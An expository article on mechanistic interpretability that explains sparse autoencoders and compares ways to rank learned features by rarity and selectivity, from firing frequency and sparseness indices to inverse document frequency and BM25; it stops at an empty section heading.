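# Ranking learned features of neural networks by how selectively they fire across data

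## What a learned feature is and why one would rank features by how often they fire

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. During training, the network acquires internal detectors, which researchers call features, for properties of its input such as a language, a part of speech, or the distance from the start of a sentence. Some features respond to almost every input, and others to fewer than one word in a hundred thousand. The idea of ranking features by how often they respond comes from text search, where a rare word in a query narrows the results far more than "the" does. Most of the work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries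 to explain trained networks by breaking them into parts that people can understand.

### Units and features

A layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call each number that comes out of the multiplication a neuron, and its value on a given input its activation. Image networks also have channels, which apply one detector at every place in the picture. A unit is either a neuron or a channel, the smallest part of the network whose activity one can read directly. A layer with d units gives each input d activations, which form a point in d-dimensional space. Language models take text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a layer produces one such point per token.

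A unit in a neural network sometimes detects one property, but often it responds to several unrelated ones, in which case it is called "polysemantic". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study of a very small language model, describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in Inception v1, an older image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

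Researchers therefore allow a feature to be a direction as well as a unit. A direction is a fixed recipe across many units, so much of this one, so much of that one, perhaps a negative amount of a third. Bricken and colleagues write the activations x of a layer on one input as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on this input. Most of the f's are zero on any one input. A feature that sits on a single unit is the special case in which d has one nonzero entry. The formula carries an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that every feature has just one dimension; a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, separates that claim from the rest of the picture, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent work on features with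 a more complicated shape. Bricken and colleagues also left open whether a network consists of features in any deep sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Local and distributed codes

A local code gives each property its own unit. The neuroscience example is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. The idea began as a joke, according to Ivanitskiy and colleagues. In a distributed representation, many units represent each property, and each unit helps represent many properties. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" turned out to be an example of this, since it also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

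Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the difference with colour. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent red, green and blue. A local code runs out of units after two colours. A distributed code can fit all three, by pointing them in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Property | Activation of unit 1 | Activation of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

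To measure how much red an input contains, one multiplies the two activations by red's two entries and adds the products. An input that is only red, at strength 0.8, has activations (0.8, 0), which give readings of 0.8 for red and −0.4 for both green and blue. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the exact input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the same triangle of directions. With red and green both at full strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the method identifies the right two colours but at half their true strength. With all three at full strength, the activations cancel to (0, 0), and white becomes indistinguishable from black. A dark red and a medium salmon also produce the same activations. If no input contains more than two of the three colours, the activations do determine the colour, but then the code cannot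 represent white or salmon.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. This works only while few features are active at once, because each active feature interferes with the readings of the others.

A distributed code can exist without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features on two units and rotate them by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, since rotating back restores the original. A polysemantic unit is therefore not proof of superposition. Their definition of superposition requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoding procedure can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. With or without superposition, counting how often a polysemantic unit fires is awkward because the count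 mixes several features.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a team at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but wrote that it was very unclear how far the result carried over to real ones. Four years later, Ivanitskiy and colleagues wrote that there was ample evidence of it in ordinary trained systems. Finding the directions is still hard. Experimenters can inspect them in a toy network, but Shi and colleagues stress that in a real network the features are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them.

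### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common tool for that estimate is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design.

The input is the list x of d activations that one layer produces on one token. An encoder multiplies x by a table of weights and adds constants to produce n scores, where n is usually much larger than d. Each score measures how well x matches one learned pattern. A rule then sets most of the scores to zero. Bricken and colleagues set negative scores to zero and, during training, penalize the total of the positive ones so that weak matches tend to vanish too. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, object that this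 penalty also shrinks the scores that should stay large, so they drop it and keep only the k largest scores (the "top-k" rule). JumpReLU instead gives each of the n scores its own learned threshold, leaves scores above their thresholds unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

The output is the sparse code, a list of n numbers that are nearly all zero. Each entry is a latent, and a latent is active, or "fires", when its entry is above zero. Each latent has one direction in the layer's space, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A decoder rebuilds the original activations by multiplying each direction by its latent's value, summing the results and adding a constant. Training compares the rebuilt list x̂ with the original x and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, the sum of squared differences ‖x − x̂‖². The colour example can be treated as a small SAE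 with three latents. On the input (0.8, 0), the scores are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. A top-1 rule keeps only red, and the decoder multiplies red's direction (1, 0) by 0.8, which gives back the input with no error. A real SAE also has to learn the directions, which takes a lot of data. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion sets of activations, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest run.

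L0 is the average number of latents active on one input position. Under the top-k rule it equals k, and under the other rules researchers measure it afterwards. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a JumpReLU SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 114 in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. A latent's firing frequency is the share of positions on which it is active. Dividing 114 by 131,072 gives an average firing frequency of about 0.09 percent, so a latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens fires more than a hundred times as often as the average latent.

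Whether a latent "fires" thus depends partly on the SAE. A moderate match may clear the threshold in one design but miss the top k in another because other latents scored higher on that token. Latents are estimates of features, and a low reconstruction loss does not guarantee that they are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space with directions, but would reveal no structure.

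### Why a dictionary needs ranking

The dictionaries are too large to read in full. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, all for one layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, of which 7 percent were dead, meaning they never fired on the data examined. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, offers search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Researchers must therefore choose which latents to look at, and their methods differ. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing text so that it activates a chosen latent, drops latents that fire on more than 2 percent of tokens or on fewer than 0.001 percent, and curates 205 by hand. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, also sets a minimum firing frequency, but then ranks the remaining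 latents by their average activation over all images and keeps the top 200 for explanation. Averaging over all images favors latents that fire often, so a ranking by rarity would lead researchers to different latents.

Rarity matters even when one looks at a single input. Only a few dozen or a few hundred latents are active on it, and the strongest are often ones that fire on nearly everything. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on the vectors with which a search model represents web passages. One passage lists incomes and prices in the 1960s. Among the latents they show for it, the strongest by far, at 4.943, is described as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text". The latent for financial and social benchmarks of 1960, the passage's actual subject, has a value of 0.903. Park and colleagues then multiply each value by the latent's inverse document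 frequency, a weight that falls as the number of passages containing the latent rises. The generic latent drops to zero and the one for 1960 moves to the top with 5.801. They picked this passage to illustrate the effect, so it is little evidence of how often the problem occurs.

Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, announced a Neuronpedia slider that hides latents above a chosen firing frequency, because some fire so often that they add noise to the search results. In the same post, he had to loosen the slider to find a latent for words that start with "z", which he expected to fire on more text than a latent for "zebra" would. Filtering out common latents can therefore remove a general one that the user is looking for.

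### Rarity, selectivity and importance

Rarity, specificity and importance to the network are separate properties of a feature, so a rare feature may not be specific, and a specific one may not matter to the network.

A feature is rare if it seldom fires. One can measure rarity by counting how often the feature fires on a dataset, without knowing what it detects. The result depends on the dataset. *ContextBench* lists a cue for Danish among its low-frequency latents, but the same latent would presumably fire often on a Danish newspaper.

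A feature is selective to the extent that it fires only on one kind of input. Counting how often it fires is not enough to judge this, since one must also know what the inputs have in common. A latent that fired on every comma and nowhere else would be perfectly selective, even though it would fire very often. A latent could also be extremely rare without being selective at all, for example if it fired on a few hundred unrelated tokens in a billion. Real dictionaries contain common latents with a recognisable trigger. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens, and reports that some follow the part of speech and others track the position in a sentence or paragraph.

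A feature is important if the network's output depends on it, which cannot be determined by observing the feature's activity alone. Shi and colleagues note that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words. On their six-level scale of claims about features, a claim of causal use requires an intervention, which means removing or altering the feature and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. Sun and colleagues tested a latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, that is so common it would sit at the bottom of any ranking by rarity. Removing its direction shifted the uncertainty of the model's predictions far more than removing those of randomly chosen latents.

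Interventions take a lot of resources, so researchers use activity to decide which features to test first. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, compares three rankings by activity, treats each as a hypothesis about which features influence the robot's behaviour, and includes a random selection of live features as a baseline.

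Different kinds of evidence on rarity rankings address each of these questions. Counting how often a latent fires shows how rare it is, for one dictionary on one dataset. Having people or language models describe a latent, then predict from the description when it will fire, gives evidence about its selectivity. Interventions give evidence about its importance. Search experiments measure whether giving rare features more weight helps to find the right document or match, which it could do even if the network itself made little use of those features.

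## Scores for rarity and selectivity

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of each of ten animals, and a network has four features that are either silent or active at strength 1. Feature A fires only on 100 of the dog photographs. Feature B also fires on 100 photographs, ten from each class. Feature C fires on all 1,000 dog photographs and no others. Feature D fires on 5,000 photographs, half of each class. A score that measures only rarity gives A and B the same value, because they fire on the same number of photographs. A score that measures only specificity can't separate A from C, since both fire only on dogs.

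### Firing frequency

Firing frequency is one count divided by another:

f = (positions on which the feature is active) / (positions examined)

The firing frequency is 0.01 for A and B, 0.1 for C and 0.5 for D. Researchers often report its logarithm, because frequencies within one dictionary can differ by factors of thousands, and on an ordinary scale the rare latents would all be bunched near zero. In base 10 the four values become −2, −2, −1 and −0.3. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking. Dead latents, which never fired, have no log frequency, so they must be left out of the plot or assigned an arbitrary minimum. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, report log frequencies for SAEs trained on vectors representing the abstracts of scientific papers. Every latent in those SAEs fired on at least one abstract, so all of them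 had a log frequency.

The count gives every activation above the threshold equal weight. A latent that activates just above zero on a thousand tokens has the same frequency as one that activates strongly on a thousand.

### Lifetime sparseness

Neuroscientists needed a score that takes account of strength, since a living neuron often fires a little even when nothing relevant is in view. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, recorded face-responsive neurons in macaques while the animals looked at 68 images, 23 of them faces. For each neuron they computed

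a = (mean r)² / mean(r²)

where r is the response to one image and both means run over all the images. If a feature is either silent or active at strength 1, squaring changes nothing, both means equal f, and a comes out as f²/f = f. With graded responses the strong ones count for more. Take a latent that fires on 1,000 of 10,000 inputs, 990 times at strength 0.1 and ten times at strength 10. Its frequency is 10 percent, but its a is only 0.004, the value of a feature that fires with equal strength on about 39 inputs.

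The largest possible a is 1, for equal responses to everything. The smallest is 1/n, for a response to just one of n inputs. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, turned the scale round and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0.990 for both A and B, 0.900 for C and 0.500 for D. The correction in the denominator has little effect with 10,000 inputs, but it would matter with 20. The terms are easy to confuse because Rolls and Tovee call a itself the "sparseness". A high value in their article means that a neuron responds to nearly everything, whereas a high S means that it responds to almost nothing.

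Multiplying all responses by a constant leaves *a* unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. Rolls and Tovee found an average *a* of 0.65 across their neurons, which fell to 0.33 when they subtracted each neuron's resting rate and set negative results to zero. They still preferred to use absolute rates, partly because theories of network storage capacity do. SAE latents rest at exactly zero, so this choice doesn't affect them, but it does affect raw units with a smooth activation function. Such a unit can take negative values, and if these cancel the positive ones in the mean, *a* drops to zero even if the unit is active on every input.

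Lifetime sparseness takes the means over inputs for one neuron, while population sparseness takes them over neurons for one input. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes for Natural Images* (2013) computes both. The two can differ greatly. For example, if the same ten latents in a dictionary of 10,000 fire equally on every input and the rest never fire, the code for each input is very sparse, but every live latent has an S of zero. In machine learning, *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* (2017) uses the lifetime version, averaging a over the hidden units of artificial networks.

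If one shuffled the labels on all 10,000 photographs, f, a and S would stay the same for every feature.

### The class selectivity index

To find out whether a feature is specific to dogs, one needs to know which photographs show dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that uses such labels. One averages the unit's activation within each class, picks the class with the highest average, and computes

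selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is that highest average and μ_rest is the mean over the remaining classes. For an image channel, they first average over all places in the picture. The index is 0 if all classes have the same average and 1 if only one class produces any activity.

C averages 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, so its index is 1. A averages 0.1 and 0, and also scores 1 because the factor of ten cancels. B and D both score 0. The index doesn't measure how much of the class a unit covers, so a unit that responded to one of the thousand dogs and nothing else would still score 1.

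Morcos and colleagues also point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. In an extreme case, a unit's activation is always 1 for the first animal, 2 for the second and so on up to 10. Its index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33, even though the animal can always be identified from the activation. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. In the running example, mutual information is 0.47 bits for C, 0.03 bits for A and zero for B and D.

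For a dead unit, the index is zero divided by zero. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add 0.0000001 to the denominator, which gives dead units a selectivity of 0. When there are many classes, the index can also be high for a unit that fires mostly on classes other than its favored one. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 classes of equal size, and a unit fires at strength 1 on 10 percent of one class and on 0.1 percent of each of the others. Its index is 0.98, but someone who took its firing as a sign of the favored class would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, because the other 999 classes together produce about ten times as many firings.

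*Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different formula. It calculates the index from the labels of the images that activate a neuron most strongly, weighting each image by the strength of the response. The index is 1 when all these images belong to one class and 0 when each belongs to a different class.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

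Precision for a class is the share of a feature's firings that fall on that class:

precision = (firings on the class) / (all firings)

Precision for dogs is 1 for A and C and 0.1, the share of dogs in the dataset, for B and D. Researchers often compute precision only on the strongest responses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Any 'Object Detectors' in the Hidden Layers of CNNs*, describe an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues, who took the 60 images that activated a unit most and had people name what the critical patches had in common. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the unit had a precision of 0.83, and any unit above 0.75 counted as an object detector.

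Sixty images are a very small part of the evidence. Gale and colleagues examined 5,210 units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the 721,536 images that it classified correctly, so the top 60 made up less than a hundredth of one percent. They replaced the human raters with the dataset's class labels and compared precision and the class selectivity index with standard measures from signal detection. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of the class on which the unit fires. The false alarm rate is the share of everything else on which it fires. One can combine them as

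informedness = recall − false alarm rate

and look for the class and the activation threshold that make this largest. Both precision and the class selectivity index turned out to give misleadingly high estimates. The units that looked most selective missed many members of their class or fired on many outsiders, and often both.

The same arithmetic applies to any network, not just AlexNet. Informedness gives A a score of 0.1, C a score of 1, and B and D scores of zero. Whether 0.1 is the right score for A depends on the labels. If A's 100 photographs are all the dachshunds in the dataset, A perfectly detects a class that the labels omit. Low recall can mean that the detector is poor or that the label is too broad, and the formula can't distinguish the two. Broad labels affect precision less, which may be a reason to prefer it for learned features.

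### Entropy across groups

Language researchers face a similar problem with groups of text. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, wanted to find the neurons that language models use for Chinese or French in particular. They fed each model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation was above zero. They then rescaled these shares to sum to 1 and took the entropy of the result:

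q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + …)

H = −(q_1 log q_1 + q_2 log q_2 + …)

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 when only one language activates the neuron and log m when m languages activate it equally. With natural logarithms, e^H can be read as an effective number of languages, so an H of 0.69 corresponds to two. Tang and colleagues call the score language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. Rolls and Tovee mention a similar neuroscience measure from 1979, "breadth of tuning", which is the entropy of a neuron's responses across stimuli, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

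If the ten animals take the place of languages, A and C have an entropy of 0, while B and D reach the maximum of 2.30. The rescaling removes the overall level of activity, so a neuron that fires on one French token in a million has the same entropy as one that fires on most French text, provided neither fires on anything else. To exclude such rarely active neurons, Tang and colleagues take the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and keep only those whose firing rate in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all the rates measured. For the largest version of LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023, that percentile was 0.515. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of filter, because inactive neurons would otherwise have low entropy trivially.

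Because of the minimum, these neurons are selective but not rare. A neuron that fires on 51.5 percent of French tokens and on no tokens in the other six languages studied fires on 7.4 percent of tokens in an equal mixture of all seven.

A "language-specific" neuron can be associated with more than one language. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 such neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, but their separate totals for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average neuron is counted for 1.5 languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) also notes that a neuron shared by several languages still qualifies if its entropy is low enough. The cutoff determines how many neurons qualify. A rule that selects the lowest 1 percent by entropy will find neurons in any network, whether or not that network treats languages separately, and *Sparse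 Subnetwork Enhancement* selects the lowest 5 percent.

The score is still in use. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to programming languages, with minimum firing rates of 0.531 and 0.554 for its two models. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies it to raw neurons and, in an adapted form, to SAEs.

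The scores for the four features are as follows, with dogs as the class for precision, recall and informedness.

| Score | A: 100 dogs | B: 10 of each animal | C: all 1,000 dogs | D: half of each animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lifetime sparseness S | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
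| Recall | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Informedness | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy across classes | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

### The threshold and the dataset

Counting how often a unit fires requires a threshold for firing. For an SAE latent, the natural threshold is zero, because the encoder sets most entries to exactly zero. Raw units have no such obvious threshold. *Sparse Coding Models* uses 4 spikes when it counts active units in brain recordings. Tang and colleagues use zero, but in LLaMA-2 each neuron's output is the product of two numbers, and they test only the first. A neuron can pass this test and still contribute almost nothing to the next layer because the second number is close to zero.

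Scores also depend on the choice of data. Rolls and Tovee's neurons had an average a of 0.33 over all 68 images, after subtraction of the resting rate, and 0.60 over the faces alone. The same neurons look fairly sparse when the images include landscapes and food, and fairly dense when they are all faces. Similarly, a text feature that fires on 60 percent of French tokens and no others has a frequency of 8.6 percent on an equal mixture of seven languages and 0.6 percent on a corpus that is 1 percent French.

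The class selectivity index and the entropy score are less affected by this, because they compute a rate within each class before comparing classes, which removes the effect of class size. Precision does depend on class size. A latent that fires on half of all Danish tokens and on one in a thousand others has a precision for Danish of 99.8 percent when half of the corpus is Danish, 83 percent when 1 percent is, and 5 percent when 0.01 percent is, even though its firing rates are the same in all three cases. Comparing the precision of features across studies therefore requires checking how common the target was in each.

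### Tokens, documents and bursts

The sparseness score S also depends on the length of time over which responses are averaged. Vinje and Gallant recorded 61 neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques while showing them short films that imitated the way the eye jumps across a scene, rests, and jumps again. When they calculated S from the responses to individual frames, each about 14 milliseconds long, it averaged 41 percent for the smallest pictures and 62 percent for the largest. When they first averaged the responses within each resting period, S fell to 23 and 45 percent, because many neurons fired in a burst just after each jump and then quietened, and the averaging smoothed out the bursts. Larger pictures gave higher sparseness with both methods.

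With language models the choice is usually between tokens and documents. A feature's document frequency is the number of documents in which it fires at least once, and dividing by the total number of documents gives a share. If a feature fires with probability p on each token, independently of the others, the chance that it appears in a document of L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

At p = 1 percent and L = 500, this is 99.3 percent, so a feature that fires on only 1 token in 100 still fires in almost every document.

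| Share of tokens | Share of 500-token documents, if firings are independent |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 100% |
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% |

Document frequency therefore cannot distinguish a feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens from one that fires on half of them. Longer documents make it uninformative for even rarer features. With 5,000 tokens per document, a feature that fires on 0.1 percent of tokens has a document frequency of 99.3 percent.

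Real features seldom fire independently from token to token. Words about tennis cluster in articles about tennis, so a feature that detects them is presumably bursty, meaning that its activations cluster too. Suppose a bursty feature fires on 20 percent of the tokens in 5 percent of the documents and nowhere else, which makes it active on 1 percent of all tokens. Its document frequency is 5 percent, compared with 99.3 percent for an independent feature with the same token count. At the extreme, a feature that fires on every token of one document in a hundred, and nowhere else, has a document frequency of 1 percent.

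Counting tokens and counting documents can rank the same two features in opposite order. A bursty feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens appears in 5 percent of documents, while an evenly spread feature that fires on only 0.1 percent of tokens appears in 39 percent. The bursty feature fires on ten times as many tokens but appears in about one eighth as many documents. Inverse document frequency is based on the document count, so it ranks topic detectors as more selective than a token-based score would, and ranks detectors for something scattered thinly through all text as less selective.

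Frequency per position and frequency per document are the same when each vector represents a whole document. O'Neill and colleagues used one vector per abstract. Their largest standard SAE keeps 64 of its 9,216 latents active on each abstract, so the average latent frequency is 0.7 percent.

### Sampling error

A firing frequency is an estimate from a sample, and for rare features the sample is often too small. A feature with a true rate of one in a million has a 37 percent chance, (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, of never firing in a million tokens. If a dictionary held 100,000 such features, about 37,000 would appear dead in a million-token sample. Another 37,000 would fire once, 18,000 twice, and 8,000 three times or more. A ranking by rarity would spread these features over several levels even though they all have the same true rate.

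If a feature never fires in n positions, the upper limit on its firing rate p is the largest rate that would leave at least a 5 percent chance of seeing no firings. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. If a feature never fires over a million tokens, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about three in a million, but we can't conclude that it is dead. For a feature that does fire, the typical relative error in the measured rate is about one over the square root of the number of firings, or 10 percent after 100 firings and 32 percent after ten. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10 percent therefore takes around 100 million tokens.

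Researchers vary widely in how long a latent must go without firing before they call it dead. O'Neill and colleagues flag a latent during training if it doesn't fire in a full pass through the data. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, count one as dead after five batches without firing (a batch is the small group of examples that a network processes in one training step). By this count, 43 percent of the latents were dead in a top-k SAE with 32 active latents per token, and 98 percent in one with three. Comparing designs within the paper's table is fair because the same window applies to all of them, but the percentages probably include latents that fire rarely.

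Burstiness makes this worse, because tokens from the same document are not independent evidence. A million tokens in 500-token documents are only 2,000 documents. If a feature is silent in all of them, the rule of three limits the share of documents that contain it to 0.15 percent. If the feature fires on a fifth of the tokens in those documents, its rate could be as high as 300 per million tokens, a hundred times the limit from treating tokens as independent.

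Small counts also bias the selectivity scores toward high selectivity. A feature that fires once in the sample has a class selectivity of 1, a precision of 1 for the class it fired on and an entropy of 0, whatever it detects. If it fires twice, on two different animals out of the ten equal classes, the index is still 0.8. Even B, which has no preference for any animal, would rarely fire exactly ten times on each in a random sample. If one class received 15 of its 100 firings and the others shared the rest equally, the index would be 0.23. The rarest features in any sample will therefore tend to look the most selective by chance alone. Requiring a minimum count before scoring reduces the effect, as does choosing the favored class on one half of the data and measuring selectivity on the other.

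## Inverse document frequency and its transfer from words to features

Document frequency comes from text search, where an engine ranks documents for a query of several words. The simplest method counts how many of the query's words each document contains, so common and rare words count equally. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rarer words more weight.

### The 1972 proposal

Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed judging how specific a term is by its use rather than its meaning. "Cocoa" has a more specific meaning than "beverage", but a term is specific in use if few documents in the collection contain it. In a collection of 797 documents about information science, the word stem "index-" occurred in 199, more than any other stem. Although its meaning is fairly precise, a search for it would return about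 a quarter of the collection, while a search for a stem that occurs in three documents would return only those three.

Spärck Jones tried deleting common terms from queries in three small collections and found that it made retrieval worse, because people phrase their requests in common words. In the Cranfield collection of 200 documents, the average request term occurred in 31.6 documents and the average vocabulary term in nine. Without the common terms, searches missed many relevant documents. In the information-science collection, the highest recall they could reach fell from 75 to 25 percent. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) search text with SAE latents instead of words. They also lost accuracy when they deleted the most common latents.

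Spärck Jones therefore kept the common terms and gave them less weight. For a term that occurs in n of N documents, the weight was

f(N) − f(n) + 1

where f(n) is the number of doublings, starting from 1, that it takes to reach n. With 200 documents, f(N) is 8. A term in 90 documents has a weight of 2 and a term in three has a weight of 7. A document that matches a request on two terms with frequencies of 15 and 43 scores 5 + 3 = 8, while one that matches on terms with frequencies of 3 and 7 scores 7 + 6 = 13. Weighted matching beat simple matching on all three collections, by as much as any other method had achieved on them, including carefully built thesauri.

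The formula that people now call IDF is the smooth version of this:

idf = log(N/n)

Robertson points out in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* that the 1972 weight is a whole-number approximation of the inverse document frequency formula, using base-2 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every weight by the same constant, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The figures below use natural logarithms.

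### Rarity as information

The chance that a random document contains the term is about p = n/N, and log(N/n) equals −log p. In information theory, −log p is the amount of information in an event of probability p, so IDF seems to measure the information in a term's presence.

This reading at least explains the logarithm. If terms occur independently, the chance that a document contains two of them is the product of their separate chances, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Adding the IDFs of the matching terms therefore gives the IDF of their combination. N/n without the logarithm would also favor rare terms, but the sum of those ratios would have no such meaning.

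Terms don't occur independently. In the Cranfield collection, the stems "bound-", "layer-" and "flow-" occurred in 73, 62 and 144 of the 200 documents. If they were independent, about 16 documents would contain all three, but Spärck Jones counted 50, presumably because many of the documents were about flow in boundary layers. The three IDFs add up to 2.51, but the −log p of the combination is 1.39.

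Robertson once favored the information reading but later considered it a poor justification. Shannon's theory describes a channel that delivers exactly one message from a fixed set, so the probabilities must sum to 1. The shares of documents containing each term need not sum to 1, and those for the three Cranfield stems sum to 1.40. On this reading, every term in a document would also carry information, so a search engine would have no reason to ignore terms that aren't in the query.

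Counting word positions instead of documents would be closer to the theory, but Robertson reports that the resulting weight has generally worked less well than IDF. The equivalent for features is −log of the firing frequency per token, so IDF's long success in text search is not direct evidence for weighting features by their token counts.

### Rarity as evidence of relevance

Robertson prefers a derivation that he and Spärck Jones published in 1976. It starts from the premise that a search should rank documents by the probability that they are relevant. For each query term, let p now be the probability that a relevant document contains it and q the probability that an irrelevant one does. The derivation assumes that the terms occur independently of each other within the relevant documents and within the irrelevant ones.

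By Bayes' rule, each query term that a document contains multiplies the odds of relevance by p/q, and each one that it lacks multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Dividing every document's odds by those of a document with none of the terms leaves the order unchanged and removes the factors for missing terms. The logarithm of what remains is a sum with one weight for each term present:

w = log [p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)]

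The independence assumption is a little weaker than before. "Boundary" and "layer" may be correlated in the collection as a whole, as long as their shared link to relevance fully accounts for the correlation. Robertson calls this weaker assumption only slightly more realistic.

Before a search, nobody knows which documents are relevant. Since nearly all of them are irrelevant to any one query, n/N is a good estimate of q. For p there is no evidence, so one assumes 0.5 for every term. Then p and 1 − p cancel, and the weight becomes

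w = log((1 − q)/q) = log((N − n)/n)

which is almost the same as log(N/n) when n is small. On this account, IDF is the relevance weight that is left when one knows nothing about relevance. A term in 5 percent of documents has a weight of 2.94. If it later turned out that only 5 percent of the relevant documents contained the term, p would equal q and the correct weight would be zero.

### BM25 part by part

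So far a term is either present or absent. BM25, a formula that Robertson and others developed for a search system called Okapi, also takes account of how often the term occurs and how long the document is. It adds up, over the query's terms,

IDF × tf(k₁ + 1) / (tf + K)

K = k₁(1 − b + b × length / average length)

where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the document, and k₁ and b are constants that one can tune.

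The first factor is the relevance weight, which reduces to IDF when there is no information about relevance. The second rises with tf but levels off. With k₁ = 1.5 and a document of average length, it is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two and 2.17 for ten. It never exceeds 2.5, so a document can't reach the top of the results just by repeating one word.

The levelling off follows from the theory behind BM25, in which a document either is or isn't about the concept that a term stands for. This hidden property is called eliteness. The term occurs at a higher average rate in documents about the concept than in documents that merely mention it. The first occurrence is the strongest evidence of eliteness, and each later one adds less. The full model requires five numbers per query term, most of which nobody could estimate, so BM25 replaces it with a simple curve of about the same shape.

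K adjusts for document length. A document may be long because it is wordy, which inflates its counts, or because it covers more topics, which doesn't, so BM25 corrects only partly for length. With b = 0.75, one occurrence counts for 0.69 in a document of twice the average length and 1.29 in one of half the average length.

### From terms to latents

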